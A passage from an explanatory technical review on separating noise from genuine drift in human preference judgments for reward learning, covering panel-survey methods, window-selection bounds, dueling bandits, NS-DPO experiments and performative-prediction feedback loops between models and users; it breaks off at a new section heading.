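They looked for change another way, by fitting a simple model for each person and session that assigns a weight to each patient feature. They then used the models from different sessions to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how much more often the predictions agreed than they would by chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12 (this measures how closely two rankings match, on a scale from −1 to 1).

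Constant noise would leave agreement the same at every interval, so this is evidence of change. But it is weak evidence of a small change, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks. The longest intervals also come entirely from the minority who completed all five sessions, and they may differ from everyone else.

Fitting a model to 60 answers also adds noise. Even in the best case, the estimated weight on a feature would have a standard error of about 1/√(60 × 0.25) = 0.26, in log-odds per typical difference in that feature. The difference between two sessions would have a standard error of at least 0.37. So two models of a person who hadn't changed would often have noticeably different weights, and only the trend over time is evidence of drift.

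### Who changed

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated scenarios and how well their session models agreed. Of these participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, 49 were consistent on repeats but had changing models, and 55 were the reverse. They then trained a small neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, and tested it on choices it had not seen. Its error rate was on average 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together did worse overall, but the gap between the groups was only 0.05.

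The 0.16 shows that unstable people are hard to predict, but not why. A rater with fixed preferences but very noisy ratings would be just as hard to predict as one whose preferences had changed.

A better test is whether a model trained on one session gets worse as time passes. For the least stable group, error rose by a statistically clear amount for three of the four sessions used for training. The regression for models trained on the first session implies that this group's error started at around 25% and rose by about four percentage points by the end of the fifth session. The most stable group's error started at around 15% and rose by about two points. These rises may include some noise, because participants who were getting bored would also have become harder to predict.

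Over the sessions, the stable participants came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, but we can't tell from the choices alone which is right. People may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the later answers deserve more weight, or they may have grown tired and started taking a shortcut, in which case the earlier ones deserve more.

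For the least stable group, the study also reports that the weights on patient features shifted more and more over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. This correlation does not by itself show strong drift, because the measure is a running total of squared differences between consecutive sessions, which can never fall and would rise from noise alone.

### Separating noise from change with three waves

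Survey researchers faced this problem long before reward learning existed. In *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969), the sociologist David Heise gave a solution that requires the same people to answer the same question on three occasions, called waves.

Let r₁₂ be the correlation between people's answers in waves 1 and 2, and likewise r₂₃ and r₁₃. Let ρ be the reliability of the question, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people and not noise. Finally, let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stabilities, meaning the correlations between people's true preferences from one wave to the next. Then

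r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Noise weakens every correlation by the same factor, ρ, however far apart the waves are. Change weakens the correlation once for each interval that passes. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third therefore removes the stabilities:

r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = ρ

Suppose raters score the same answers in January, February and March, and neighbouring months correlate at 0.63 while January and March correlate at 0.567. Reliability is 0.63 × 0.63 / 0.567 = 0.70. Stability is 0.567 / 0.63 = 0.90 per month, or 0.81 over both months. A researcher with only two months of scores would see a correlation of 0.63 and might think that preferences had changed a great deal, even though most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was noise.

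Reliability stays at 0.70 however long the researcher waits, but stability keeps falling if people continue to change at the same rate. After four months, stability would be 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and drift would weaken the correlation more than noise does.

The method depends on three assumptions. Errors in different waves must be independent, the question must be equally reliable each time, and January's preference must affect March's only through February's. Memory can easily break the first assumption. If raters remember last month's answers and repeat them, neighbouring correlations might rise from 0.63 to 0.68 while the January–March correlation stays the same. The formula would then give a reliability of 0.82 and a two-month stability of 0.70 instead of 0.81. The lower stability would look like extra drift, although people had only remembered their answers. Wu gives some reason to think that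 memory for such choices is poor, but also cites experiments in which people who were told they had chosen a particular face later favoured it, so asking the question can itself change the preference.

Heise's method also can't detect a change that all raters share. If every rater's preference for short answers grew by the same amount, their positions relative to each other would stay the same, and the estimated stability would be 1.00. A reward model trained on January's judgments would still be wrong in March. Researchers therefore also need to track the average preference, as the Arena study did.

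A developer could apply the method to pairwise choices by giving raters the same 20 comparisons in each wave and counting how often each rater picks, say, the longer answer. The panel would need to be fairly large. With 100 raters, each correlation in the example would have a standard error of about 0.06, so an estimated stability of 0.90 could easily have come out at 0.80 or 1.00. The kidney data have enough people and waves for a similar analysis.

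### What long panel studies find

Political scientists have tracked people's opinions for much longer than anyone has tracked their views of chatbots. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse reported in 1964 that Americans' answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion. Christopher Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) argued instead that most people had stable opinions and that vague questions measured them badly. Both agreed that most of the instability was not drift, in the sense of lasting change.

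Kiley and Vaisey reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), using far more questions. They took 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. They then compared two explanations for why people's answers change. If people have settled dispositions and their answers only fluctuate around them, an answer from four years ago should predict today's as well as one from two years ago. If people update their views and keep the new ones, the more recent answer should predict better.

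The results were mixed but favoured the view that people have settled dispositions. Most of the change in people's answers was temporary or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also somewhat more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

This is reassuring about background drift in broad values, but it applies only partly to preferences about AI answers. Someone's view of abortion has had decades to settle, while her view of how chatty an assistant should be may be a few months old. The panels also ended in 2014, so they can't show whether talking to a persuasive AI system every day changes people's views.

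### The balance over days and weeks

For most people, noise is several times larger than drift over periods of up to two weeks. In the kidney study, participants departed from their usual choices 6–20% of the time, while the error of a model trained on their first session rose by roughly two to four points over up to two weeks. The repeated ratings of AI answers, taken three days apart, can't be split into noise and drift in the same way, but a lasting change of taste in three days is unlikely to explain most of the 32% disagreement. The pattern across "slightly better" and "much better" ratings also fits noise.

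The exceptions are people who have a reason to change their minds. Someone new to a task may still be working out what matters to her, as some of the kidney participants perhaps were. Someone who has just discovered that the hotel a chatbot recommended was fully booked has changed her mind permanently, however noisy her other ratings are. Neither "drift" nor "noise" quite describes the answers of people with no opinion, because they have no preference that could drift.

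The balance between drift and noise is different for a pool of raters, because averaging many judgments cancels independent errors but not a change the raters share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, split its human judgments into random halves and found that the overall preferences estimated from each half correlated at about 0.97. This suggests that most of the independent noise had cancelled, but it can't rule out drift, because both halves come from the same collection period and any change shared by all the raters would appear equally in each.

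## How much drift can a learner ignore?

A developer who pools thousands of judgments should compare drift with the noise that remains after averaging, which is much smaller than the noise in a single answer. Averaging does not shrink a change that all raters share, so drift too small to notice in any one person's answers can become the largest error in a big dataset. That error may still be too small to matter.

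### The best window of data

A developer who suspects drift can throw out the oldest judgments. The rest will be more current but fewer, so their average will be noisier. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, analyse this trade-off for a stream of independent observations whose distribution may change at every step. If a learner uses only the latest r observations, its expected error about the present is at most

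C/√r + D(r)

Here C/√r is the statistical error from having only r observations. C is larger when the learner chooses from a more flexible family of functions. D(r) is the drift error, the largest distance between the current distribution and any earlier one in the window. Mazzetto and Upfal define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the average of any function in the family. A change in the distribution that leaves all of these averages the same therefore counts as zero drift.

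Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ per observation, so that D(r) is at most rΔ. The window that minimises the sum is then

r* = (C / 2Δ)^(2/3)

With the best window, the drift error is half the statistical error. If it is still less than half when the window contains every judgment, discarding old judgments would only make the estimate worse. A developer can use this condition to define "preferences barely changed while we collected the data".

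Rater noise makes drift harder to detect and, in theory, also lowers the amount of drift a learner can tolerate. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises older results for labels without noise. In that case, a learner can keep its error rate at ε as long as the drift per observation, Δ, stays below roughly ε²/d, where d measures the complexity of the family of functions. When labels are noisy, the learner needs more of them and has to use older ones. Its error with the best window of past labels is about (dΔ)^(1/3), so the tolerable drift is only about ε³/d. For an error of 10% and d = 10, ignoring constants, the limits are 0.001 without noise and 0.0001 with it.

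These are worst-case limits, which assume that preferences drift in whatever direction hurts the learner most. Actual drift may do much less damage.

### A gap that narrows by 0.02 a month

Suppose raters prefer concise answers to long ones of the same quality. Over three months of data collection, the preference gap narrows by 0.02 a month, from 1.03 to 0.97. It averages 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% win rate for the concise answers. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons learns a gap of about 1.0, so its estimate is about 0.03 too high when collection ends.

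The standard error of the estimate is 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the win rate. It is 0.071 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.0071 with 100,000. The lag is 0.03 in both cases, so the standard error falls below it at about 5,650 comparisons.

The developer could shorten the lag by using only recent data. If the comparisons arrive at a steady rate, an estimate from the last w months reflects the middle of that window and lags by 0.01 × w. The table adds the lag to the standard error and shows which window makes the total smallest.

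| Comparisons in three months | Total error using all of them | Best window | Total error using the best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.101 | All three months | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | Last 48 days | 0.047 |
| 100,000 | 0.037 | Last 22 days | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | Last 10 days | 0.010 |

Up to about 1,400 comparisons, the developer should use all of them. Beyond that, the best window gets shorter as the data get denser. A developer who ignores the dates gains almost nothing from going beyond 100,000 comparisons, because the total error cannot fall below the lag of 0.03. With the best window, the error keeps falling, and ten times as much data divides it by 2.2, compared with 3.2 if preferences were fixed.

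But an error of 0.03 hardly matters here. The reward model predicts a win rate of 73.1% when the true figure is 72.5%. It would rank the answers wrongly only if the average gap had been below 0.03, meaning that raters split more evenly than 51 to 49. A light penalty on the policy can still magnify such near-ties. At a penalty weight of 0.05, if raters are now evenly divided and the starting model was too, an error of 0.03 makes the trained policy write the concise answer 65% of the time. This is a real distortion, but it matters little when raters as a group favor neither answer.

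The standard errors in the example are also correct only if every comparison is independent. If 100 raters supply all 100,000 comparisons, and their personal gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error can't fall below 0.05 however many comparisons each rater makes. The lag of 0.03 would then always be the smaller error. Lowering this limit to 0.03 would take about 280 raters. Developers with a small group of raters therefore have more reason to worry about who is in the group than about drift.

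Errors that raters share are harder to deal with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, whereas a rater's state may shift with workload, breaks, time on task and the content seen earlier. Preference datasets typically record only the prompt, the answers and the choice, which is not enough to check for such shifts. Suppose a vendor's raters all work longer shifts as a deadline approaches, and tired raters favour short answers because they are quicker to read. Their tastes have not changed, but averaging won't remove the error because they all make it. Keeping only the most recent data would make the error worse, since the raters were most tired in the final weeks.

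### Two years after release

If the gap keeps narrowing by 0.02 a month after people start using the model, it falls by another 0.48 over 24 months, to 0.49, and the error grows from 0.03 to 0.51. Users then prefer the concise answer about 62% of the time, while the reward model still predicts 73%.

No choice of window could have prevented this. Mazzetto and Upfal's bound applies to the distribution at the moment of the last observation. A developer who had used only the final ten days of data would have started with a nearly perfect estimate and ended with an error of 0.48. Collecting more data before release would not have helped either.

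Concise answers still rank first after two years, so a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer would behave correctly. But any gap that narrowed at the same rate would have reversed by now if it averaged less than 0.51 during collection, which corresponds to raters splitting more closely than about 62 to 38. Many choices between two competent answers are that close.

The rate of 0.02 a month is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for the average comparison. The Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models were consistent with a change of at most about 0.014 a month in the average gap. The weight of a single feature, such as length, could still change faster than the average gap.

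### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula for r* requires Δ, which a developer rarely knows. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this by choosing the window from the data. Their algorithm extends the window back as far as it can while a single rule still explains nearly all the labels. If no rule fits any more, the correct rule must have changed. This inference works because their labels contain no noise. Human raters contradict themselves even when their preferences are stable, so failing to find one rule that fits all their choices does not show that their preferences have changed.

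Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm allows for noise when choosing how many recent observations to use. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the latest r observations with the latest 2r. If the two sets differ by no more than four times the statistical error, it accepts the longer window. If they differ by more, preferences have probably changed, and it stops at r. It never estimates the drift itself, which is often impossible because each moment may supply only one observation.

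Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the error from the best window, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If there was no drift, the algorithm does almost as well as one that knew there was none and used all the data.

Mazzetto and Upfal's bound also handles preferences that change often but never go far. Suppose people want brisk answers on weekdays and chatty ones at weekends. Older methods add up all the changes and so treat last month's data as badly out of date. Mazzetto and Upfal's bound depends only on how far any past distribution lies from the current one. In their example, the distribution moves by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ from its current position. With Δ = 0.001, the older approach would keep about 100 observations and guarantee an error of around 0.1, whereas theirs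 can use the entire record and guarantee an error approaching 0.001 (again ignoring constants).

Constants matter in practice. In the worked example with 100,000 comparisons, the average gaps for the last month and the last two months differ by 0.01. This is less than four standard errors, about 0.05, so the algorithm would keep doubling the window, even though the best window is 22 days. It reacts only to drift that stands out clearly from the noise. Comparing windows is also computationally hard for many families of functions. Mazzetto and Upfal work it through only for classification and linear regression, which are much simpler than a reward model built from a large language model.

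Some researchers simply assume a window in which preferences are fixed. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people watch an AI agent act and give it continuous numerical feedback. Their standards drift as they watch, so the method treats those standards as constant for only five seconds at a time. Each five-second window contains ten scores, which the method turns into 45 pairwise comparisons, ignoring differences smaller than 5% of the rater's range. It then trains a reward model on the comparisons from all the windows. Comparisons cancel out changes in how strict a person is, but not changes in what they like. The method also gives comparisons from the first minute the same weight as those from the last.

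### Changes that don't need tracking

A learner that only has to give good answers can ignore more drift than one that has to estimate every gap. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies how much more. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly shows a user two of K options and observes which one the user prefers. The algorithm's loss in each round is the average shortfall of the two options against the current best one. An option that would lose to the best one 60% of the time has a shortfall of 0.1.

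Suk and Agarwal count a change in preferences as significant only when it leaves the algorithm with no safe option. An option stops being safe once its total shortfall over some stretch of rounds reaches

√(K × number of rounds)

With ten options, the threshold is a total shortfall of 100 over 1,000 rounds, or an average of 0.1 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, it is 1,000, or 0.01 per round. A significant shift has occurred once every option has exceeded this threshold at some point since the last significant shift.

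The threshold comes from the loss an algorithm incurs while learning which option is best. Even with fixed preferences, this loss is about √(K × number of rounds) in the worst case, where K is the number of options. If an option's total shortfall is smaller than this, the user loses no more by keeping it than by searching for a better one.

A change therefore never matters if the best option remains the best, because that option has no shortfall. *ANACONDA*, an earlier paper on the same problem, makes this point and adds that a change in the order of two poor options shouldn't matter much either. Even a new favourite can be insignificant. If users come to prefer B to A by 51 to 49, an algorithm that keeps offering A for 1,000 rounds loses 10 in total, far below the threshold of 100. In the worked example, the gap between concise and long answers changes every month for over two years without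 a significant shift.

Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm whose total loss grows with √(K × L̃ × T), where K is the number of options, L̃ the number of significant shifts and T the number of rounds. It doesn't need to know L̃ in advance. Bounds for the first algorithms for this problem used the total number of changes instead of L̃. *ANACONDA* gave a bound that counts only significant shifts, but it grows in proportion to K instead of √K. Suppose there are ten options and 100,000 rounds, and preferences change 49 times, but only two of the changes are significant. All the changes together divide the rounds into 50 periods, and the significant ones divide them into three. Using these numbers of periods and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is about 7,100 if every change counts, 5,500 for the algorithm in *ANACONDA* and 1,700 for Suk and Agarwal's.

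This result depends on two conditions about preferences. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A's margin over C must be at least as large as A's margin over B and B's margin over C, but no larger than those two margins combined. Suk and Agarwal prove that the task can be impossible unless both conditions hold. In their counterexample, B is always almost tied with A and with C. On a random half of the rounds A is certain to beat C, and on the other half C is certain to beat A. B is the safe choice because it is never more than slightly worse than the best option. But every comparison looks like a coin toss to the algorithm, so it can't identify B as the safe choice. Its loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though no significant shift ever happens.

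The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, because an answer that nearly ties with two others must have nearly the same score as each of them. A single rater may come close to satisfying them, but a pool of raters with different tastes may not, since its majority votes can even form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Unlike most reward learning, the bandit algorithm keeps collecting users' preferences between options, so it can detect when its current choice stops being safe. A reward model that stays fixed after release can ignore the same insignificant changes, but it will also fail to detect significant ones.

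### A test with artificial drift

Son and colleagues tested what happens when direct preference optimisation (DPO) ignores drift. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Keswani and colleagues note that, like RLHF, it assumes stable preferences. Son and colleagues let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model change over time. Their method, NS-DPO, gives older comparisons less weight rather than learning a separate score for every date. It multiplies each comparison's training loss by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every time step since the comparison was made. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13 or 14 steps, and one from 99 steps earlier has 0.6% of its original weight. At γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

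For the theory, they assume that d numbers describe the ideal policy at each time step, and add up how far those numbers move from one step to the next. The total must not exceed a known limit B_T, called the variation budget. With a suitable γ, the final policy's shortfall against the best policy for current preferences is then of the order of

d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. For a fixed budget, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods with stable preferences need only four times as much. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, B_T grows along with the length of the record, and the bound gets worse as more data come in. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the total movement grows more slowly than √n. The budget also counts movement back and forth in full, so weekday and weekend preferences would use it up quickly.

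Son and colleagues first ran a small simulation with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences stayed the same for the first third, shifted gradually towards a different set of features in the middle third, and then stayed there. Ordinary DPO did worst on the final preferences. NS-DPO ranked over 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. This range includes the value their formula recommends for this amount of drift, about 0.94. Training on only the last 33 steps reached a similar accuracy but took longer, and windows that extended into the period of change did worse.

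Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on data with built-in drift. In one experiment, they used two existing reward models in place of raters. The first labelled all comparisons before a switch date, and the second labelled all those after it. The researchers varied the date and the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed, then measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs the way the second reward model did.

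When the old and new preferences disagreed on up to 70% of comparisons, ordinary DPO did as well as NS-DPO. When they disagreed on more than that and the switch came late, ordinary DPO fell behind by as much as 20 percentage points. The table helps explain this pattern by showing the share of training labels that contradict the new preferences.

| Comparisons on which old and new preferences differ | Switch at step 51 of 100 | Switch at step 66 | Switch at step 81 |
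|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 70% | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| 90% | 45% | 59% | 72% |
| 100% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Ordinary DPO treats outdated labels as noise and can still learn the right ranking as long as most labels are correct. If 35% are outdated, the data are about as unreliable as many ordinary preference datasets, but if 80% are, the model learns the old preferences. The share of outdated labels is only a rough guide. Judged by it, ordinary DPO should learn the old preferences in the late switch at 70% disagreement, yet Son and colleagues report no advantage for NS-DPO there.

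The 70% figure means only that accounting for time didn't help; both methods may still have been inaccurate. It also comes from one dataset. When Son and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts and switched the labels from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, NS-DPO was already ahead at 70% disagreement if the switch came late. However, they set γ using the date of the switch, which a real developer would not know.

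Gradual change also hurt methods that ignored time. When the labels moved from helpfulness to safety over the middle third of the record, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points. In another test, the labels were based on survey questions about global issues and shifted gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of pairs correctly, while the methods that ignored time ranked about 55% correctly. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference, so the model evidently didn't learn from the dates that later labels mattered more.

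All of this drift was artificial. No one changed their mind, and Son and colleagues assigned the dates at random. For the survey test, they chose answers on which the two countries' probabilities differed by at least 20 points. The simulations suggest that training can still work with far more drift than the Arena votes showed in 2024. They provide little evidence about drift that the model itself influences, because the schedule was fixed before training began and the model could not alter it.

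Son and colleagues also found that NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, and they recommend it when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have changed. The version published at ICML in July 2025 makes the same claim. But discounting old data makes the estimate noisier. With γ = 0.95 and 100 time steps, it is about as noisy as if the developer had discarded 60% of the comparisons. In the worked example with 1,000 comparisons, discounting would cut the lag from 0.03 to 0.011 but raise the standard error from 0.071 to 0.115. With 100,000 comparisons, the reduction in lag would outweigh the added noise.

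### Learning preferences at the time of use

Discounting makes a model current only up to the date of its last judgment, so it can't account for changes in the two years that follow. Some later work tries to infer preferences while people use the system. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that takes a few recent choices as part of its input and infers the new reward from them without retraining. Choices alone don't determine the reward in this setting, so the method also uses how long the person took to decide. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that continually updates its estimate of how much weight a person gives to each of several competing goals.

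A system of this kind uses a very short window, which removes most of the lag but leaves a lot of noise. In the worked example, an estimate of the gap based on only twenty recent choices would have a standard error of 0.50, about as large as the error that the fixed reward model built up over two years.

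## Does the error fade or build up from one model generation to the next?

Newer judgments reduce the lag caused by background drift, but they don't remove drift that the previous model caused in the people giving them. Suppose users have no preference between concise and long answers, but a quirk of training makes a model write slightly long ones. After months of reading them, users come to like long answers a little more. The developer collects new judgments, finds this preference and trains the next model to satisfy it. That model reinforces the preference and pushes it slightly further. The developer sees no error because the reward model fits the latest judgments at every step.

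### A simple model of compounding

Let d(k) be the induced drift after k generations, measured as a change in the preference gap. The simplest model of the loop is

d(k+1) = g × d(k) + s

where s is the new push from each model and g is the carry-over factor, the share of existing drift that one generation passes on to the next. If g is below 1, the drift levels off at s/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, it never stops growing. The table starts from no drift and uses s = 0.03, a push that would move evenly divided users to just under 51% in favour of long answers.

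| Carry-over factor g | Drift after 10 generations | Drift after 30 generations | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 4.9 | No limit |

At g = 0.5, compounding only doubles a tiny initial push. At g = 0.9, it multiplies the push by ten, and about 57% of the users end up preferring long answers. At g = 1.1, 62% prefer them after ten generations and over 99% after thirty.

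Drift therefore grows without limit only if the carry-over factor g is at least 1, but a factor slightly below 1 can still do damage. The long-run drift is 0.60 at g = 0.95 and 3.0 at g = 0.99. The two cases are also hard to tell apart from early results. After ten generations, the drift is 0.29 if g is 0.99 and 0.31 if g is 1.01, although only the first will level off.

The value of g depends on how often the developer retrains. Suppose a monthly schedule has g = 0.5 and s = 0.03. If influence builds up and fades at the same daily rate whatever the schedule, daily retraining would have g = 0.977 and s = 0.0014, and the drift would still level off at 0.06. A product like Cursor Tab, which retrains every few hours, could therefore have a carry-over factor very close to 1 and be no riskier than one that retrains twice a year.

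### What goes into the carry-over factor

Drift can survive into the next generation because people remember it, or because the next model teaches it to them again. We can write this as

g = p + c × e

Here p is the share of the drift that users would keep even if the next model were neutral, e is the share of the drift that shows up in the new training judgments, and c is how far users move for each unit of drift the reward model has learned.

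Suppose p = 0.5 and c = 0.4, and all the judgments come from influenced users, so e = 1. Then g = 0.9 and the drift levels off at 0.30. If half the judgments come from people who have never used the system, e falls to 0.5, g falls to 0.7, and the drift levels off at 0.10. If all the judgments came from such people, the drift would still level off at 0.06, because users would remember some of the earlier influence and each new model would add its own.

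The drift can grow without limit only if each model adds back more drift than people lose. A model that just mirrors its users can't do this, because moving towards a model that shares your taste leaves your taste unchanged. Some step in the loop has to exaggerate people's preferences. Training with a light penalty can do this by turning a near-tie between raters into a strong habit of the model. Users who learn what a normal answer looks like from the model's output might then shift by more than the gap in preferences that the model learned.

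This exaggeration stops once the model nearly always writes the favoured kind of answer. Real drift would therefore eventually depart from the last row of the table, but it could still end at a point where almost everyone agrees.

### When retraining settles

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the defaults it helped to cause.

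Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, meaning a model that retraining would leave unchanged. They prove that it does if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The minimum curvature of the training loss is γ, and the larger it is, the less the trained parameters can shift when the data change. The smoothness of the loss, β, is the most its slope can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Retraining therefore settles if people's data change little in response to the model and the model changes little in response to their data.

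Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the carry-over factor. If the ratio is 0.8, at most 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

Above the limit, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so each new model predicts the opposite of the last. Users who tire of whatever style the current model overuses could similarly lead a developer to alternate between concise and long answers.

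The theorem doesn't cover most reward models, because it needs a loss with some minimum curvature everywhere. The Bradley–Terry loss flattens out as gaps get large, and the loss of a neural network can curve in either direction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a result that fits the Bradley–Terry loss better. Suppose the log-odds of each choice are the sum of a stable signal, which the model can't influence, and g times the current model's own estimate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, retraining then gives exactly

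next gap = stable signal + g × current gap

This has the same form as the equation for drift. If the stable signal is 0.5 and g is 0.5, the gap settles at 1.0, twice what people would have preferred without the model.

Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle when g is above 1. With squared error, a penalty of weight δ divides the right-hand side by 1 + δ, so at g = 1.1 and δ = 0.5 the effective carry-over factor is 0.73. The final estimates are the wrong size, but they are proportional to the stable signal and so preserve its ranking. According to Hardt, if clicks on a platform are 90% due to its display ranking and 10% due to quality, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality.

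This conclusion depends on the feedback being equally strong for every kind of answer. When it varies, Hardt's formula scales each estimate separately. With no penalty, each estimate settles at signal/(1 − g), where g is the carry-over factor. Suppose accuracy has a stable signal of 0.3 and a carry-over factor of 0.2, while flattery has a signal of 0.1 and a factor of 0.8. Accuracy settles at 0.375 and flattery at 0.50, so the ranking reverses. It seems plausible that people get used to some qualities more easily than others, although nobody has measured these factors for chatbot answers.

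Developers can also reach stability without any limit on how strongly people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves this for a random mixture of the models produced during training, provided that the training method does about as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data. In the example where predictions alternate between 0 and 1, a learner that averages all past outcomes, rather than using only the latest, would settle close to one half.

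### Agreement because people adapted

At a stable point, the data collected after release give the developer no reason to change the model, but the model may not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable model predicts 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time.

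If we replace the coin with a user who would choose long answers 70% of the time on her own, she chooses them 75% of the time at the stable point, and the reward model is exactly right about her. As with Alice's assistant, only the influence test could reveal a problem.

Aiming for the smallest error would make this worse. In the coin example, the model with the lowest average error predicts heads 83% of the time and moves the true figure to 77%. Its predictions are too high, but they also make the coin easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the overestimate raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Stable and optimal models also differ in reinforcement learning. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that existing retraining methods aim for stable policies that may be suboptimal.

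A developer can check stability by retraining once and seeing whether the result is the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the best model is much harder, because it requires knowing how people would have responded to models that nobody released.

### A threshold for locking in false beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. In its mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements of it. In every round, the language model combines the users' current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each user combines with their own measurements.

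The users' mistake is to treat the broadcast as independent evidence when it contains their own earlier reports. They count the same evidence twice, become too confident and pass this confidence back to the model. Let λ1 be the weight that the model gives to each user's belief and λ2 the weight that each user gives to the model's. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

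If this product is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, the probability of that is zero. In numerical tests, the group's estimates converged towards the true value when the product was 0.9, while all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value.

With 100 users, the group crosses the threshold if both weights exceed 0.1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The dependence on N also fits reward learning poorly, because the language model in their analysis adds up its users' confidence, while a reward model estimates a typical preference. Doubling the number of raters makes that estimate more precise but doesn't widen the preference gap. If the model's weights on its users add up to 1, the product is λ2, and lock-in requires users to trust the model more than themselves.

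Double counting may also be partly avoidable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to discount reports that derive from earlier AI output. In each of three rounds, the models received one AI-derived report and up to three simulated human repetitions of it, none of which added new evidence. Their beliefs drifted 65–91% less than those of the comparison models. But this discounting requires records of where each report came from, and a rater's choice between two answers doesn't reveal which earlier chatbot shaped her taste.

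Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, to play 100 people with opinions on a question from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views.

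The agents' opinions converged on all four questions tested, ending at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure by her own ideals, the agents' average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. However, the prompts described the authority as an expert and told the agents how much to trust it. The simulation therefore shows what can happen if people defer to a model that repeats their own views, but it doesn't measure how much real people defer.

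### A year of ChatGPT conversations

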